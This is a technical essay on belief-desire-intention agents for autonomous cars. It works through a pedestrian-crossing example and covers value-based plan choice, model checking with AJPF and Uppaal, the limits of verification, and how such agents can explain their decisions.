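  guard:    crossing_ahead is present
            can_stop is absent
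  body:     brake as hard as possible
            contact remote staff
```

Suppose the van blocks the view and the car is travelling at 11.2 m/s. The first three rows of the table show what happens if nobody is behind the van, and the last row shows what happens if a pedestrian steps out.

| Distance to crossing | Change in beliefs | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | `crossing_ahead` added | Plans 1 and 2 match the trigger, but only Plan 1 passes its guard |
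| About 31 m to 10 m | None | Plan 1 continues while the controller slows the car at 1.5 m/s² |
| 4 m, nobody there | `kerb_clear` added | Plan 3 replaces Plan 1, and the car speeds up |
| 10 m, pedestrian steps out | `pedestrian_in_view` added, with `can_stop` present | Plan 4 stops the car in just under 10 m |

If the kerb comes into view in the same cycle as a pedestrian, the agent adds both beliefs before it checks any guards. Plan 3 then fails its guard, and Plan 4 runs. The last step of Plan 4 makes the agent treat the crossing as a new one, so Plan 1 applies again. This matters when a second person is still behind the van.

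Throughout, the agent keeps its longer-term intention of taking the passenger to their destination. Rao and Georgeff's design lets several intentions coexist, with some suspended, so the car can wait for a pedestrian without abandoning the trip.

### Where values enter the agent

Guards suit values that the team does not want the car to trade away. Plan 2 is unavailable without a clear view of the kerb, however late the passenger is. Small differences in a guard's wording matter. Plan 1 runs when `kerb_clear` is absent, so a failed scanner makes the car slow down. If the guard had required a belief that the kerb was hidden, a failed scanner might have let the car pass at full speed. Traffic rules can also become guards. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) sketches a plan triggered by a potential collision, with a pedestrian ahead as the guard and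 a check for a safe gap as the action.

A guard only permits or forbids a plan, so the agent needs another way to choose among the permitted ones. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017), in *No Pizza for You*, attach scores to plans for their effects on values. They draw on VSD and van de Poel's values hierarchy, and their example is a robot that chooses meals for an elderly person. Eating a frozen meal raises the health score by 10, for instance, while eating toast lowers it by 10. The importance of a value *v* when the agent pursues a goal *g* is:

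*CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))*

Here *sal* is the value's relevance to the goal, *T* is its target level and *S* is its current level, which falls over time if nothing supports the value. The function *f* turns the shortfall into a degree of urgency. After several unhealthy meals, health becomes more urgent, and the robot becomes more likely to choose the frozen meal.

This works for meals because their effects add up for one person. It would be dangerous as a way to protect pedestrians. Suppose safety and mobility both have a target of 100 and equal relevance, and *f* leaves the shortfall unchanged. Keeping speed adds 5 to mobility and takes 10 from safety, while slowing does the reverse. In this simplified version, the agent multiplies each effect by the value's current importance and adds the results:

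| Current levels | Score for keeping speed | Score for slowing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility 60, safety 50 | 5×40 − 10×50 = −300 | −5×40 + 10×50 = 300 | Slow |
| Mobility 60, safety 95 | 5×40 − 10×5 = 150 | −5×40 + 10×5 = −150 | Keep speed |

The second car has driven carefully all day, so its safety level is high and it treats safety as less urgent. But its caution at ten earlier crossings does not protect the person behind the van. A team could still use these scores to choose between plans that have already passed their guards, such as a smoother stop and a quicker one.

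An explicit ethical ranking can help when no ordinary plan will work. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, note that an autonomous system will sometimes have to choose whether to obey a rule. In their approach, designers rank ethical concerns by seriousness, and the agent compares plans by the concerns they would violate. For example, a child might run out 5 m ahead, too close for the car to stop in time. If injuring someone ranks as more serious than crossing a solid line, the agent would prefer swerving into an empty oncoming lane to braking in its own lane, provided the controllers could manage the swerve. However, a label that records only whether a plan violates a concern leaves out how severe the violation is. Hitting someone at 2 m/s and at 9 m/s would both count as causing injury, whereas the violation scores in a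 rulebook would distinguish them.

The designers also have to justify the ranking. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee that such a system is correct, and point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. A team can use interviews to find concerns it has missed, but it still has to give its own reasons for the ranking.

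### Driving agents that researchers have built

*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that drives a simulated taxi around a grid. The agent collects passengers, avoids stationary obstacles, and refuses a ride if it believes that an obstacle occupies the pick-up or drop-off point. The simulation classes the damage each obstacle would do to the vehicle as low, moderate or high. When obstacles leave no clear way out and a collision is unavoidable, the agent heads for the obstacle that would do the least damage.

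This criterion is easy to program and check, but it protects the car rather than people. None of the obstacles in the grid are people, but on a real street a pedestrian would usually damage a car less than a wall would, so the rule could steer the car towards the pedestrian. Fernandes and colleagues meant to demonstrate verification and did not propose the rule for real roads. Still, it shows that a BDI agent can follow a clearly written and fully checked plan that its designers would have rejected after talking to a single pedestrian.

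*A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle* (Alves, Dennis and Fisher, 2021) takes its priorities from the UK Highway Code. Its agent follows three of the Code's 14 rules on road junctions. It approaches the junction, checks for a stop or give-way sign, watches for other road users, waits if it finds any, looks for a safe gap and then enters. The names of its goals include the rule numbers, so the log shows which rules the agent applied. The plan for a give-way sign also records the vehicle as having stopped, although the rule only requires it to give way. Such simplifications are easy to overlook, but readable plans at least make them possible to find. The agent works on a nine-by-nine grid with randomly generated signs, road users and gaps. It does not model speed, trajectory or collision avoidance.

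*Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues, 2021) connects a BDI agent to cameras, a laser scanner and controllers, and tests it in a car park, both in simulation and on a physical vehicle, a small electric Tata Ace. While the vehicle is moving, a separate program estimates how likely each possible movement is to succeed, and the agent picks the likeliest. This lets the agent use probabilities without storing them as beliefs. The parking spaces need printed markers, and the researchers write the agent's reasoning in a restricted form of English that they consider hard to extend to a car that can drive anywhere.

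*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) covers many more rules by leaving the driving to another system. Its program, RoTRA, advises cars of any design. The car sends its beliefs, its intentions and whether the context is standard or an emergency. A rule applies if its context matches and every belief and intention in it appears in the car's message. RoTRA returns actions marked "must", which have legal force, or "should", which are recommendations. For example, if the car reports seriously reduced visibility, it must turn on its headlights and should turn on its fog lights.

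Collenette and colleagues went through 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules for the program. They split some rules into several and left out others, such as the advice against wearing tinted glasses when visibility is poor. RoTRA does not check whether its recommendations conflict, and the car makes the final decision. RoTRA also relies on the car to report its beliefs truthfully. The researchers mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during tests, as a reason not to assume this.

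These projects show that a BDI agent can handle a narrow driving task and hold a large body of traffic rules. They are weaker evidence that it can drive at speed among unpredictable people.

### Umbrello and Yampolskiy's proposal

Umbrello and Yampolskiy propose combining VSD and the BDI model with "decision matrix algorithms". Research with stakeholders would supply the values, the BDI structure would keep the high-level reasoning visible, and the algorithms would rank the relationships in the data on which the car bases its actions. To their knowledge, their article is the first to assess VSD for explainability and verifiability in self-driving cars. It does not include an implementation or define "artificial stupidity", a phrase in its title.

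The label "decision matrix algorithm" covers many learned methods, including neural-network regression. The main example is AdaBoost, which trains a series of simple classifiers and combines their answers by weighted vote. Each new classifier is trained with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. AdaBoost could classify a shape at the kerb as a pedestrian or a bin, but deciding what the car should do about a pedestrian is a different task. Umbrello and Yampolskiy write that these algorithms rank the relationship between "data sets and values". "Values" here seems to mean numbers in the data, and AdaBoost does not turn such numbers into moral values.

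Umbrello and Yampolskiy concede that the rigid structure of BDI and of their algorithms excludes built-in learning, planning and adaptation, yet AdaBoost is a learning method. The two claims can be reconciled if engineers train the algorithm beforehand and then freeze it, so that the car does not learn on the road.

The algorithm is better placed in the abstraction layer, where it can decide whether to add `pedestrian_in_view` while the plans remain readable. An engineer can then check that the car gives way whenever it holds that belief, but must test separately how often the classifier misses a pedestrian. If the algorithm instead chose between plans, the reason for slowing would be the outcome of perhaps hundreds of weighted votes, which would undo much of the benefit of using a BDI agent.

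Rao and Georgeff's basic BDI design has no planning component, but engineers can add one. The survey *Planning in BDI agents* describes architectures that use planning algorithms to write plans from scratch or to guide the choice between existing ones.

Umbrello and Yampolskiy suggest further research on how human actions can become transparent to the car, for example when a pedestrian waves it on. The library above has no belief for such a gesture, so the car would remain at the crossing while the pedestrian waited for it to go. Adding a `waved_on` belief would be easy, but deciding whether a child's wave should count would require the kind of stakeholder research that VSD provides.

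### Can written plans cover an open road?

The five plans for the crossing fail even in an easy case. Suppose a pedestrian is in plain view when the car is 60 m away. The agent adds `pedestrian_in_view`, but the guards of Plans 4 and 5 fail because `crossing_ahead` is still absent. At 40 m the agent adds `crossing_ahead`, but Plans 1 and 2 fail because there is a pedestrian. No plan runs, so the car continues at 11.2 m/s towards someone it has already detected. The plans also don't handle a van pulling in after Plan 2 has started, because none of them is triggered by the loss of `kerb_clear`.

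Rao and Georgeff argue that engineers can address such problems by adding plans one at a time, without rewriting the others. When developers of an air-combat simulator replaced conventional code with plans, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. A sixth plan, with `crossing_ahead` as its trigger and a visible pedestrian as its guard, would close the first hole. But the new plan can interact with the old ones, so the team has to check the whole library again. Model checking explores every reachable state, so it is well suited to finding such holes.

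A catch-all plan would also help. If no other plan applies, the car could slow down and contact remote staff. This is safer than carrying on, but a car that often meets unexpected situations would keep stopping in traffic.

Situations that the agent's beliefs cannot represent are a more serious difficulty. If the abstraction layer has no belief for floodwater, no guard can refer to it, and a planning algorithm that works with the same beliefs cannot account for it either. Dolgov's objection to hand-picked lists of variables applies here. Engineers can restrict the car to an operational design domain where surprises are rarer, which is partly why a BDI agent suits a car park much better than a city street.

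On open roads, a BDI agent is probably most promising when used alongside a learned model. The model can respond to details that nobody listed, while the agent applies the rules that people agreed on. RoTRA allows for this arrangement, since Collenette and colleagues designed it for cars whose software may be secret or may contain neural networks. Waymo's onboard checking layer plays a comparable role, although Waymo does not describe it as a BDI agent. The learned model must be able to output what it has detected and what it is about to do, and a pure end-to-end model may have no readable beliefs or intentions to send to the agent.

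A language model could help write plans by turning a traffic rule or a pedestrian's complaint into a draft, which an engineer would review and test before any car used it. Asking a language model for a new plan while the car is moving would be riskier, because the answer might come too late for a pedestrian 10 m away and nobody would have checked the plan. The agent could test the plan against its guards, but those cover only what its beliefs can express. A plan to drive through floodwater would pass every guard if the agent had no belief about water.

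## Verifying that the agent keeps to its requirements

The five plans for the half-hidden crossing had two gaps that a careful reader could find by hand. A real driving agent would have many more plans, and no reader could trace every order in which it might acquire its beliefs. A model checker does this search automatically. It either proves that a stated property holds in every state the program can reach, or returns a sequence of steps that leads to a violation.

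### How the search works

An agent's state is everything that affects what it does next, mainly its beliefs, goals and current plan. The crossing library uses four yes-or-no beliefs, which can combine in 16 ways. Since the agent is running one of five plans or none, it has at most 96 states, ignoring how far each plan has got. A model checker follows every path through these states, while a test drive follows only one. The checker stops following a path when it reaches a state it has already examined, so a finite search can cover journeys of any length.

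*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey on agents built from language models, describes a standard way to check whether a program satisfies a required property. The checker negates the property and turns the result into a small abstract machine that accepts only runs in which the property fails. It then steps this machine and the program together. Any run that both can complete is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

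The number of states is the method's main limit. It doubles with each added yes-or-no belief, so ten more beliefs would raise it from 96 to about 98,000.

Model checking has found faults in real driving software. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes its use on Alice, the car that the California Institute of Technology built for the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American government competition for driverless vehicles. One of Alice's programs combined commands from the path-following software with the organisers' emergency-stop signals. Model checking showed that an early version lacked the properties its engineers required.

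### Writing a property

Engineers state properties in temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary "and", "not" and "if … then". For BDI agents they also need words for what the agent believes and does. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define a language with both:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ p | Always: *p* holds now and in every later state |
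| ◇ p | Eventually: *p* holds now or in some later state |
| p W q | Unless: *p* holds until *q* does, and if *q* never does, *p* holds for ever |
| B p | The agent believes *p* |
| G p | The agent has the goal *p* |
| I p | The agent has the goal *p* and has selected a plan for it |
| A p | The last action to change the environment was *p*, and the agent took it |

At the crossing, the requirement "the agent does not speed up unless it believes the kerb is clear" becomes *¬A speed_up W B kerb_clear*. Here ¬ means "not", A marks an action, B marks a belief, and W means "unless", which is built from other operators. If the agent never comes to believe the kerb is clear, it must never speed up.

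A team needs "eventually" requirements as well as "always" requirements, because a car that never leaves the depot satisfies every rule about what it must not do. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a car could wait at an empty crossing for a week and still meet the requirement to eventually drive on.

### The speed cap as a property

Suppose the abstraction layer adds the belief `view_blocked` when part of the kerb at the crossing is hidden, and `full_speed` is the agent's instruction to drive at 11.2 m/s. The rule that the agent never exceeds the cap while it believes the view is blocked then becomes:

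*□ ((B crossing_ahead ∧ B view_blocked) → ¬A full_speed)*

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The checker should test the property at the end of each reasoning cycle, once the agent has had a chance to respond to new beliefs.

The checker also needs something to supply the beliefs. Instead of simulating a street, the team can write a short program that supplies them in every combination and order. The five-plan library then fails in at least three ways:

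| Counterexample | Why the agent stays at full speed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 2 starts beside a clear kerb, then a van pulls in | No plan has the loss of `kerb_clear` as its trigger | Add a plan that slows the car |
| A pedestrian is already in view when the car is 40 m from a partly hidden kerb | Plans 1 and 2 both fail their guards | Add a plan for giving way |
| The agent believes both `kerb_clear` and `view_blocked` | Plan 2 passes its guard | Assume that the two beliefs never occur together, and test the abstraction layer for this |

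The first two are the gaps already found by hand. The last is a false alarm if the abstraction layer derives both beliefs from the same count of hidden patches, an assumption the team has now written down. If the checker finds no counterexample after these changes, the property holds in every run of the program that meets the assumption.

The proof covers only the agent's instructions, so the car may still break the requirement. If the van pulls in when the car is 12 m from the crossing, the agent can order the lower speed at once. But the car needs 4 m to slow from 11.2 to 7.8 m/s, even braking at 8 m/s², and the cap applies after only 2 m.

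The property can also hold trivially, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If a faulty scanner never supplies `view_blocked`, the agent can pass every parked van at full speed without violating the property. Replacing *B view_blocked* with *¬B kerb_clear* helps, for the same reason that Plan 1's guard tests for the absence of `kerb_clear`. The new version still holds trivially if the map omits the crossing and the agent never believes `crossing_ahead`. It also doesn't protect against a scanner that wrongly reports a clear kerb.

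### Why check what the agent believes?

People on the street would prefer a proof that the car never hits anyone (*□ ¬bad*). To prove this, engineers would have to model tyres, brakes, weather and pedestrians, and the result would depend on assumptions hidden in those models. Dennis and colleagues propose checking instead that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening (*□ B ¬bad*). They argue that it is most crucial to establish that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

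Checking the agent's choices is feasible because there are finitely many of them, while their physical effects are usually infinite. The checker gives the agent every possible combination of inputs, so the result doesn't depend on predicting what will happen on the street. If the team needs an assumption, such as that a repaired part works again, it adds the assumption to the property being checked, where a reader can see it.

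The principle also resembles how people judge a human driver, by asking whether the decision was reasonable given what the driver could see. But a driver has a duty to look, and an agent with no sensors would never believe that anything was unsafe. A design team therefore needs separate requirements for what the car must be able to detect.

One of their examples is a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Other researchers had already proved that a particular distance formula prevents collisions. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that tries to drive at the speed limit, and proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe:

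*□ (A accelerate → B safe)*

Together, the two proofs support a claim about the whole car if the software calculates "safe" correctly, which Dennis and colleagues say they assume. If a programmer left out the distance covered during the reaction time, the proof about the agent would still hold.

### The platooning study

Kamali and colleagues applied this approach to their platoons, in which automated vehicles follow a human-driven leader. They wanted to check the actual program that runs in each vehicle because they considered this important for safety certification. Many model checkers work on a simplified model of a program, which may leave out the line that contains a mistake.

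They used Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a checker for BDI programs that run on Java. It builds on Java PathFinder, which executes a program in a modified virtual machine so that it can go back and try every alternative. One property was that a vehicle with the goal of joining does not start changing lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. They checked the case in which agreement never arrives. They also proved that the vehicle starts the lane change if agreement arrives and it is not yet in the correct lane, so an agent that does nothing would fail the check.

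AJPF is slow because it runs the real program. In a satellite example from Dennis and colleagues, it took an hour and 19 minutes to cover 16,609 states, or about 3.5 states a second. At that rate, the 96 states of the crossing library would take half a minute and 98,000 states about eight hours. However, Dennis and colleagues found that time does not rise steadily with the number of states. AJPF also could not represent how long anything takes. Kamali and colleagues therefore divided the requirements into properties of a single agent's beliefs, goals and actions, and timing properties of the whole platoon. They checked the timing properties with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks.

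A theorem recombines the results. For two vehicles, the whole system *S* consists of agents *A₁* and *A₂*, the vehicles and their surroundings *V₁* and *V₂*, and the communication link *C*. A prime marks a simplified version, and ‖ means "running together with". Suppose the checkers establish that:

- *V₁′ ‖ A₁ ‖ C′* satisfies *φa*
- *V₂′ ‖ A₂ ‖ C′* satisfies *φa*
- *V₁ ‖ A₁′ ‖ C ‖ A₂′ ‖ V₂* satisfies *φt*

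Then *S* satisfies both *φa* and *φt*.

The simplified vehicles and link have no clocks, so a message that must arrive within three seconds in the real version need only arrive eventually in the simplified one. The simplified version therefore allows everything the real one does and more, and any rule that holds for all its behaviour also holds for the real behaviour. Each agent property concerns only one agent's own beliefs, so the separate results can be combined. The simplified agents, *A₁′* and *A₂′*, keep their inputs and outputs but have no beliefs. Removing the beliefs does not affect the timing because the researchers treat the agents' reasoning as fast and give it no timing.

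The theorem applies only if no property mixes the two subjects, as "the agent believes that it will finish within five seconds" does. The speed cap can be checked in two separate parts. AJPF could check that the agent orders the lower speed, and Uppaal could check that the car reaches 7.8 m/s within 2.5 seconds of the order. Braking gently at 1.5 m/s², the car takes about 2.3 seconds to slow down.

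The agent verification took around 12 hours. Uppaal checked the timing properties for a leader and three following vehicles in less than three seconds. It proved that a vehicle that completes the procedure takes 50 to 90 seconds to join the platoon, or 30 to 50 seconds to leave it.

These bounds depend on the durations that the researchers entered. The paper lists 5 to 15 seconds for adjusting a gap and 15 to 25 for changing lanes. Leaving consists of one of each, or 20 to 40 seconds in total, so the model probably contained a longer duration or a delay that the paper does not list. An engineer would have to find out which before relying on the bounds.

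The researchers also wanted to add a procedure for keeping the platoon safe when messages arrive late, and another for breaking it up when the delay is too serious. Including both created so many states that AJPF could not verify any property, so the verified program contained neither. These omissions matter because a platoon with 5 m gaps most needs sound decisions when communication fails.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

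Ten years later, researchers still use AJPF for BDI agents. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends using them together because AJPF checks the code that will run, and checking it in advance doesn't slow the agent down. The paper also suggests translating the properties into ordinary language so that stakeholders can check that they match the requirements. For example, a pedestrian could then object that a rule about "full speed" doesn't cover being startled.

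Recent agents can still be very small. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) describe a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Conventional software steers it, while a separate BDI agent with a single plan stops it if an obstacle comes within 5 cm. The robot is required to stop immediately, but AJPF still cannot express deadlines, so they proved only that an agent that believes it is too close will eventually believe it has stopped.

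In the published code, the agent can believe it has stopped while its wheels are still turning, because the plan adds the belief `stopped` straight after sending the stop command. The printed part of the checking program supplies `stopped` at random but never supplies `too_close`. Unless the full program supplies it elsewhere, the property held trivially. The laboratory tests provide better evidence, because the robot stopped every time the researchers moved an obstacle into its way. Benjumea and colleagues make no claim about the safety of the whole system, and they point out that stopping near a hazard may itself be unsafe.

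The most realistic test of model checking on a car's decision layer involves conventional code. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (König, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2024) reports on a motorway planner that Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad were developing. The researchers' tools translate more than 1,000 lines of the planner's C++ code into a model and place it on a simulated three-lane road. Other cars can brake, accelerate and change lane almost freely, as long as the planner's car could still avoid a crash by reacting at once.

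The checker found two faults. In one, the planner tracked only the nearest car ahead. When that car moved out of the lane, the planner treated the road as clearing and accelerated, although a car further ahead was braking hard. In the other, the planner monitored only the neighbouring lane and merged into a car that was entering it from the far side. The engineers confirmed both faults by replaying them in a simulator with the full driving software. The researchers say ordinary testing could also have found them, but with considerably more effort.

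The time needed depended on the number of other cars and on whether the checker limited the length of the runs it examined:

| Other cars | Limited length | Unlimited length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 2 | About 1 minute | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | About 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | About 2 minutes | 5.7 days |
| 10 | 20 minutes | Not reported |

A limited search can find faults but cannot prove that there are none. The figures for unlimited searches with three and four cars come from only three completed runs, and other runs went on for days or weeks without finishing. König and colleagues therefore see the method mainly as a way to find faults during development.

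*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) verifies the controllers that carry out the planner's decisions. The method first calculates a set of states from which the car can always stay safe. It then only needs to check that one step of the controller's code keeps the car inside that set. This check takes minutes, and the method also works for some small learned controllers.

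*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) studies Autoware, an open-source driving system, and notes that few researchers have formally verified controller code from a practical system. Ishii proved that a simplified controller reaches its target if certain conditions hold at every step, then measured how often the real code met those conditions in simulation. With a tolerance of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the code met the conditions and reached the target in 84% of the recorded stretches in a simple simulator and 77% in a more realistic one. In every stretch where the code met the conditions, it also reached the target.

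With that tolerance, a car set to drive at 7.8 m/s could travel at 8.6 m/s. It would then need 11.7 m to stop, and the pedestrian is 10 m away. The agent would have to cap the speed at 7.0 m/s to leave enough room for the error.

Software can also check decisions during the drive. *Mosaic* (2026) combines several planners and rejects any manoeuvre that would lead to an at-fault collision. It records which planner proposed the manoeuvre and why the manoeuvre failed the check. Its forecast assumes that other road users keep their present speed, so it could not anticipate a pedestrian whom the sensors have not yet detected.

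Engineers may also get help writing the models. *PAT-Agent* (2025) turns a description in ordinary language into a formal model, runs a model checker on it, and uses any counterexample to repair it. This could save a lot of work, but a repaired model that passes the check may no longer match the car, so somebody has to compare the model with the car.

### What a proof about beliefs leaves open

Perception errors are the largest gap in the verification, and proving more about the agent's plans would not reduce them. Suppose the abstraction layer wrongly reports a clear kerb at one half-hidden crossing in a thousand, and a robotaxi passes 100 such crossings a day. About once every ten days, the car will drive past a hidden kerb at full speed while still satisfying the verified property. Engineers can measure this error rate only by comparing the layer's reports with what was really on the street.

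The model of the environment can also leave out the danger. König and colleagues assume perfect perception and advance their simulated road in one-second steps. These steps were short enough to reveal two real faults on a motorway, but the whole emergency at the crossing could happen between two steps. The researchers say it is unclear what a proof on their model means for the real car. They trust counterexamples more because they can replay them in the full software.

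Finally, the property itself may be wrong, as with the least-damage rule that Fernandes and colleagues verified for their simulated taxi. Checkers cannot detect values that were left out of the requirements, but they can help find requirements that contradict each other. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* proposes using Uppaal to search for conflicts among traffic rules. According to the paper, the priorities between these rules will probably have to vary with the situation.

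### Yampolskiy's argument that verification has limits

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that complete verification is impossible even in theory. A proof is only as trustworthy as the person or program that checked it. That checker could be faulty, so it needs checking too, and so on without end. In practice the chain usually stops at a human being, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Yampolskiy applies this to mathematics and to all software, and considers artificial intelligence especially difficult to verify because it can learn and act in situations its designers did not foresee. He suggests that more capable systems are less likely to be predictable, controllable or verifiable.

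The regress applies to the crossing agent, since AJPF may contain errors, as may Java PathFinder, the computer's processor and the engineer's reading of the result. But additional checks can make these doubts small. If a checker wrongly passes one faulty program in a thousand, and a second checker with unrelated weaknesses does the same, both will pass about one faulty program in a million. The rate would be higher if the checkers shared a mistake, such as a misreading of the requirement. Yampolskiy accepts that confidence can grow in this way, and writes that suitable methods can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". He and Umbrello later proposed using BDI agents, partly because they are easier to verify.

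His other arguments are weaker for a program this small. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. In the crossing example, a team needs an answer for only one program, with a fixed set of plans and a finite number of states, and an exhaustive search can provide it. The agent does not learn on the road, and it represents anything unfamiliar as a combination of beliefs that the checker has already tried.

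The argument is much stronger for the car as a whole. Yampolskiy quotes researchers who doubt that anyone can list all the features of an environment that a model should include, and robotaxis have already failed to handle floodwater and smoke. A team working on the crossing with money left after the first proof would therefore probably gain more by measuring how often the scanner misses a hidden kerb than by buying a second checker.

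## Producing explanations that are true and useful

Model checking can show that a BDI agent slows the car whenever it lacks a clear view of the kerb, but a passenger who has never heard of the proof may still wonder why the car is slowing on an empty road. The agent's log can provide the reason, because it records the plan the agent ran and the beliefs that allowed it. In experiments, however, even correct explanations have annoyed people or lowered their confidence, so designers also have to decide how much to tell passengers and when.

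### Working backwards from an action

*The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that answers questions about agents written in Gwendolen, the language of the platooning agents. While the agent runs, the prototype records when a belief appears, a guard succeeds, or the agent selects a plan or takes an action. Storing these changes uses far fewer resources than storing the agent's full state at every step, and the prototype can still reconstruct what the agent believed at any moment.

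To answer a question, the program follows the events backwards. The agent took an action because a plan it had selected contained that action, and it selected the plan because certain beliefs satisfied the guard. For the half-hidden crossing, with nobody behind the van, the log might look like this:

| Time | Distance to crossing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 40 m | `crossing_ahead` added |
| 0.0 s | 40 m | Guard of Plan 1 succeeds: `kerb_clear` and `pedestrian_in_view` are absent |
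| 0.0 s | 40 m | Agent selects Plan 1 |
| 0.8 s | 31 m | Agent orders 7.8 m/s, "hidden-kerb requirement" |

Suppose the passenger now presses a "why?" button. The agent's goal is to get past the crossing on the way to the destination, and the guard of the plan it chose was satisfied because the two beliefs were absent. The program must also determine why the agent did not use Plan 2, which would have kept the car at 11.2 m/s. Koeman and colleagues log only the guards that succeed, so the program would reconstruct the agent's beliefs at 40 m and test Plan 2's guard against them. That guard fails because `kerb_clear` is absent.

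Koeman and colleagues translate such terms with a dictionary that engineers write for each application. A careless entry can make a correct answer misleading. The agent adds `kerb_clear` when no part of the kerb is hidden from the scanner, but a passenger who reads "the kerb is clear" will think that nobody is standing there. "The car can see the whole kerb" is closer to what the belief means.

The passenger's answer could then be "Slowing down because the car can't see the whole kerb at the crossing." The agent has no belief about vans, so the answer doesn't blame the parked van, even though that would sound more natural. A broken scanner would also leave `kerb_clear` absent, and blaming the van would then give the passenger a false explanation.

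### Why this and not that?

Full explanations get longer as an agent has more plans. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shortens them by explaining only why the agent did one thing instead of another. Its rules drop the goals that both options serve and the conditions that only made earlier actions possible, and keep the conditions and preferences that bear on the choice between them. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, but the answer to "why not a colleague's card?" has two: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

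At the crossing, these rules would keep Plan 1's whole guard. Comparing it with the guard of the rejected plan narrows the answer to `kerb_clear` for "Why slow down instead of keeping your speed?" and to the absence of a pedestrian in view for "Why slow down instead of stopping?" Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, likewise use triggers, guards and the execution trace to answer contrastive questions about agents written in AgentSpeak, another BDI language.

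Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans to measure how much shorter contrastive answers are than full explanations. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length as the full one grew.

People who ask why often don't name the alternative they have in mind. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a dataset of users' questions to robots, only 28% of the why-questions name one. When a question doesn't, Winikoff's program considers every alternative open to the agent at that point and keeps any reason relevant to at least one. This makes the answer longer but avoids guessing which alternative the person meant. A car's screen could avoid the problem by offering two buttons, "Why not keep going?" and "Why not stop?"

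A question can also have a false premise. If a passenger asks why the car turned left and the log contains no left turn, Winikoff's rules give the answer "I didn't". Systems without such a log can be easier to mislead. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) showed five driving scenes to LLaVA, a neural network that answers questions about images. LLaVA explained the scenes correctly when the questions were straightforward, but failed when they had a false premise.

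### Explanations that cite values

If several plans pass their guards, a complete explanation also has to cover how the agent chose among them. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, draws on the psychologist Bertram Malle's finding that people explain their own behaviour by citing beliefs, desires and "valuings", which express a positive or negative attitude to an action or its result. Winikoff and colleagues therefore attach value effects to an agent's options, as in the earlier work on the meal-choosing robot, and include the resulting preferences in the agent's explanations.

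For each choice, their program reports up to four things: the condition that made the chosen option possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, any option the agent tried without success, and the agent's preference among the options still available. An agent might explain that it went to the coffee shop because it had money, the colleague with the good coffee machine was out, and it preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

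A car could apply this to how it slows down. It reaches 7.8 m/s at 10 m before the crossing whether it brakes at 1.5 m/s² from about 31 m away or at 3 m/s² from about 21 m away. Braking harder saves about 0.2 seconds. If the agent scores both plans and chooses the gentler one, it can truthfully report that it ranked comfort above saving that time.

The same method would not mention the pedestrian's safety, although safety is the main reason for slowing. The guard has already excluded Plan 2, so the agent never compares safety with delay. The designers made that comparison when they wrote the guard. To mention safety, the program has to trace the label "hidden-kerb requirement" back to the norm behind it. It could then add "so that it can stop if someone steps out". This is a practical reason to keep the links between values, norms and requirements in a form that software can read.

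Explanations can also attribute preferences to the car that it does not have. Winikoff and colleagues treat an available option that the agent did not choose as one it valued less. But Gwendolen, by default, takes the first suitable plan in the order the programmer listed them. If that order was accidental, "the car preferred a smoother ride" is plausible but false. Winikoff's later rules treat choices made in a fixed order separately, and the explanations for these choices cite only the conditions that ruled out earlier options.

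### The crash investigator's questions

On another day, suppose the abstraction layer wrongly reports that no part of the kerb is hidden. The car approaches at 11.2 m/s, and a pedestrian steps out when it is 10 m away. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², the car hits her at about 7.4 m/s. The log reads:

| Time | Distance to crossing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 45 m | `kerb_clear` added |
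| 0.4 s | 40 m | `crossing_ahead` added; guard of Plan 2 succeeds; agent selects Plan 2 |
| 3.1 s | 10 m | `pedestrian_in_view` added, with `can_stop` absent; agent selects Plan 5 and brakes |

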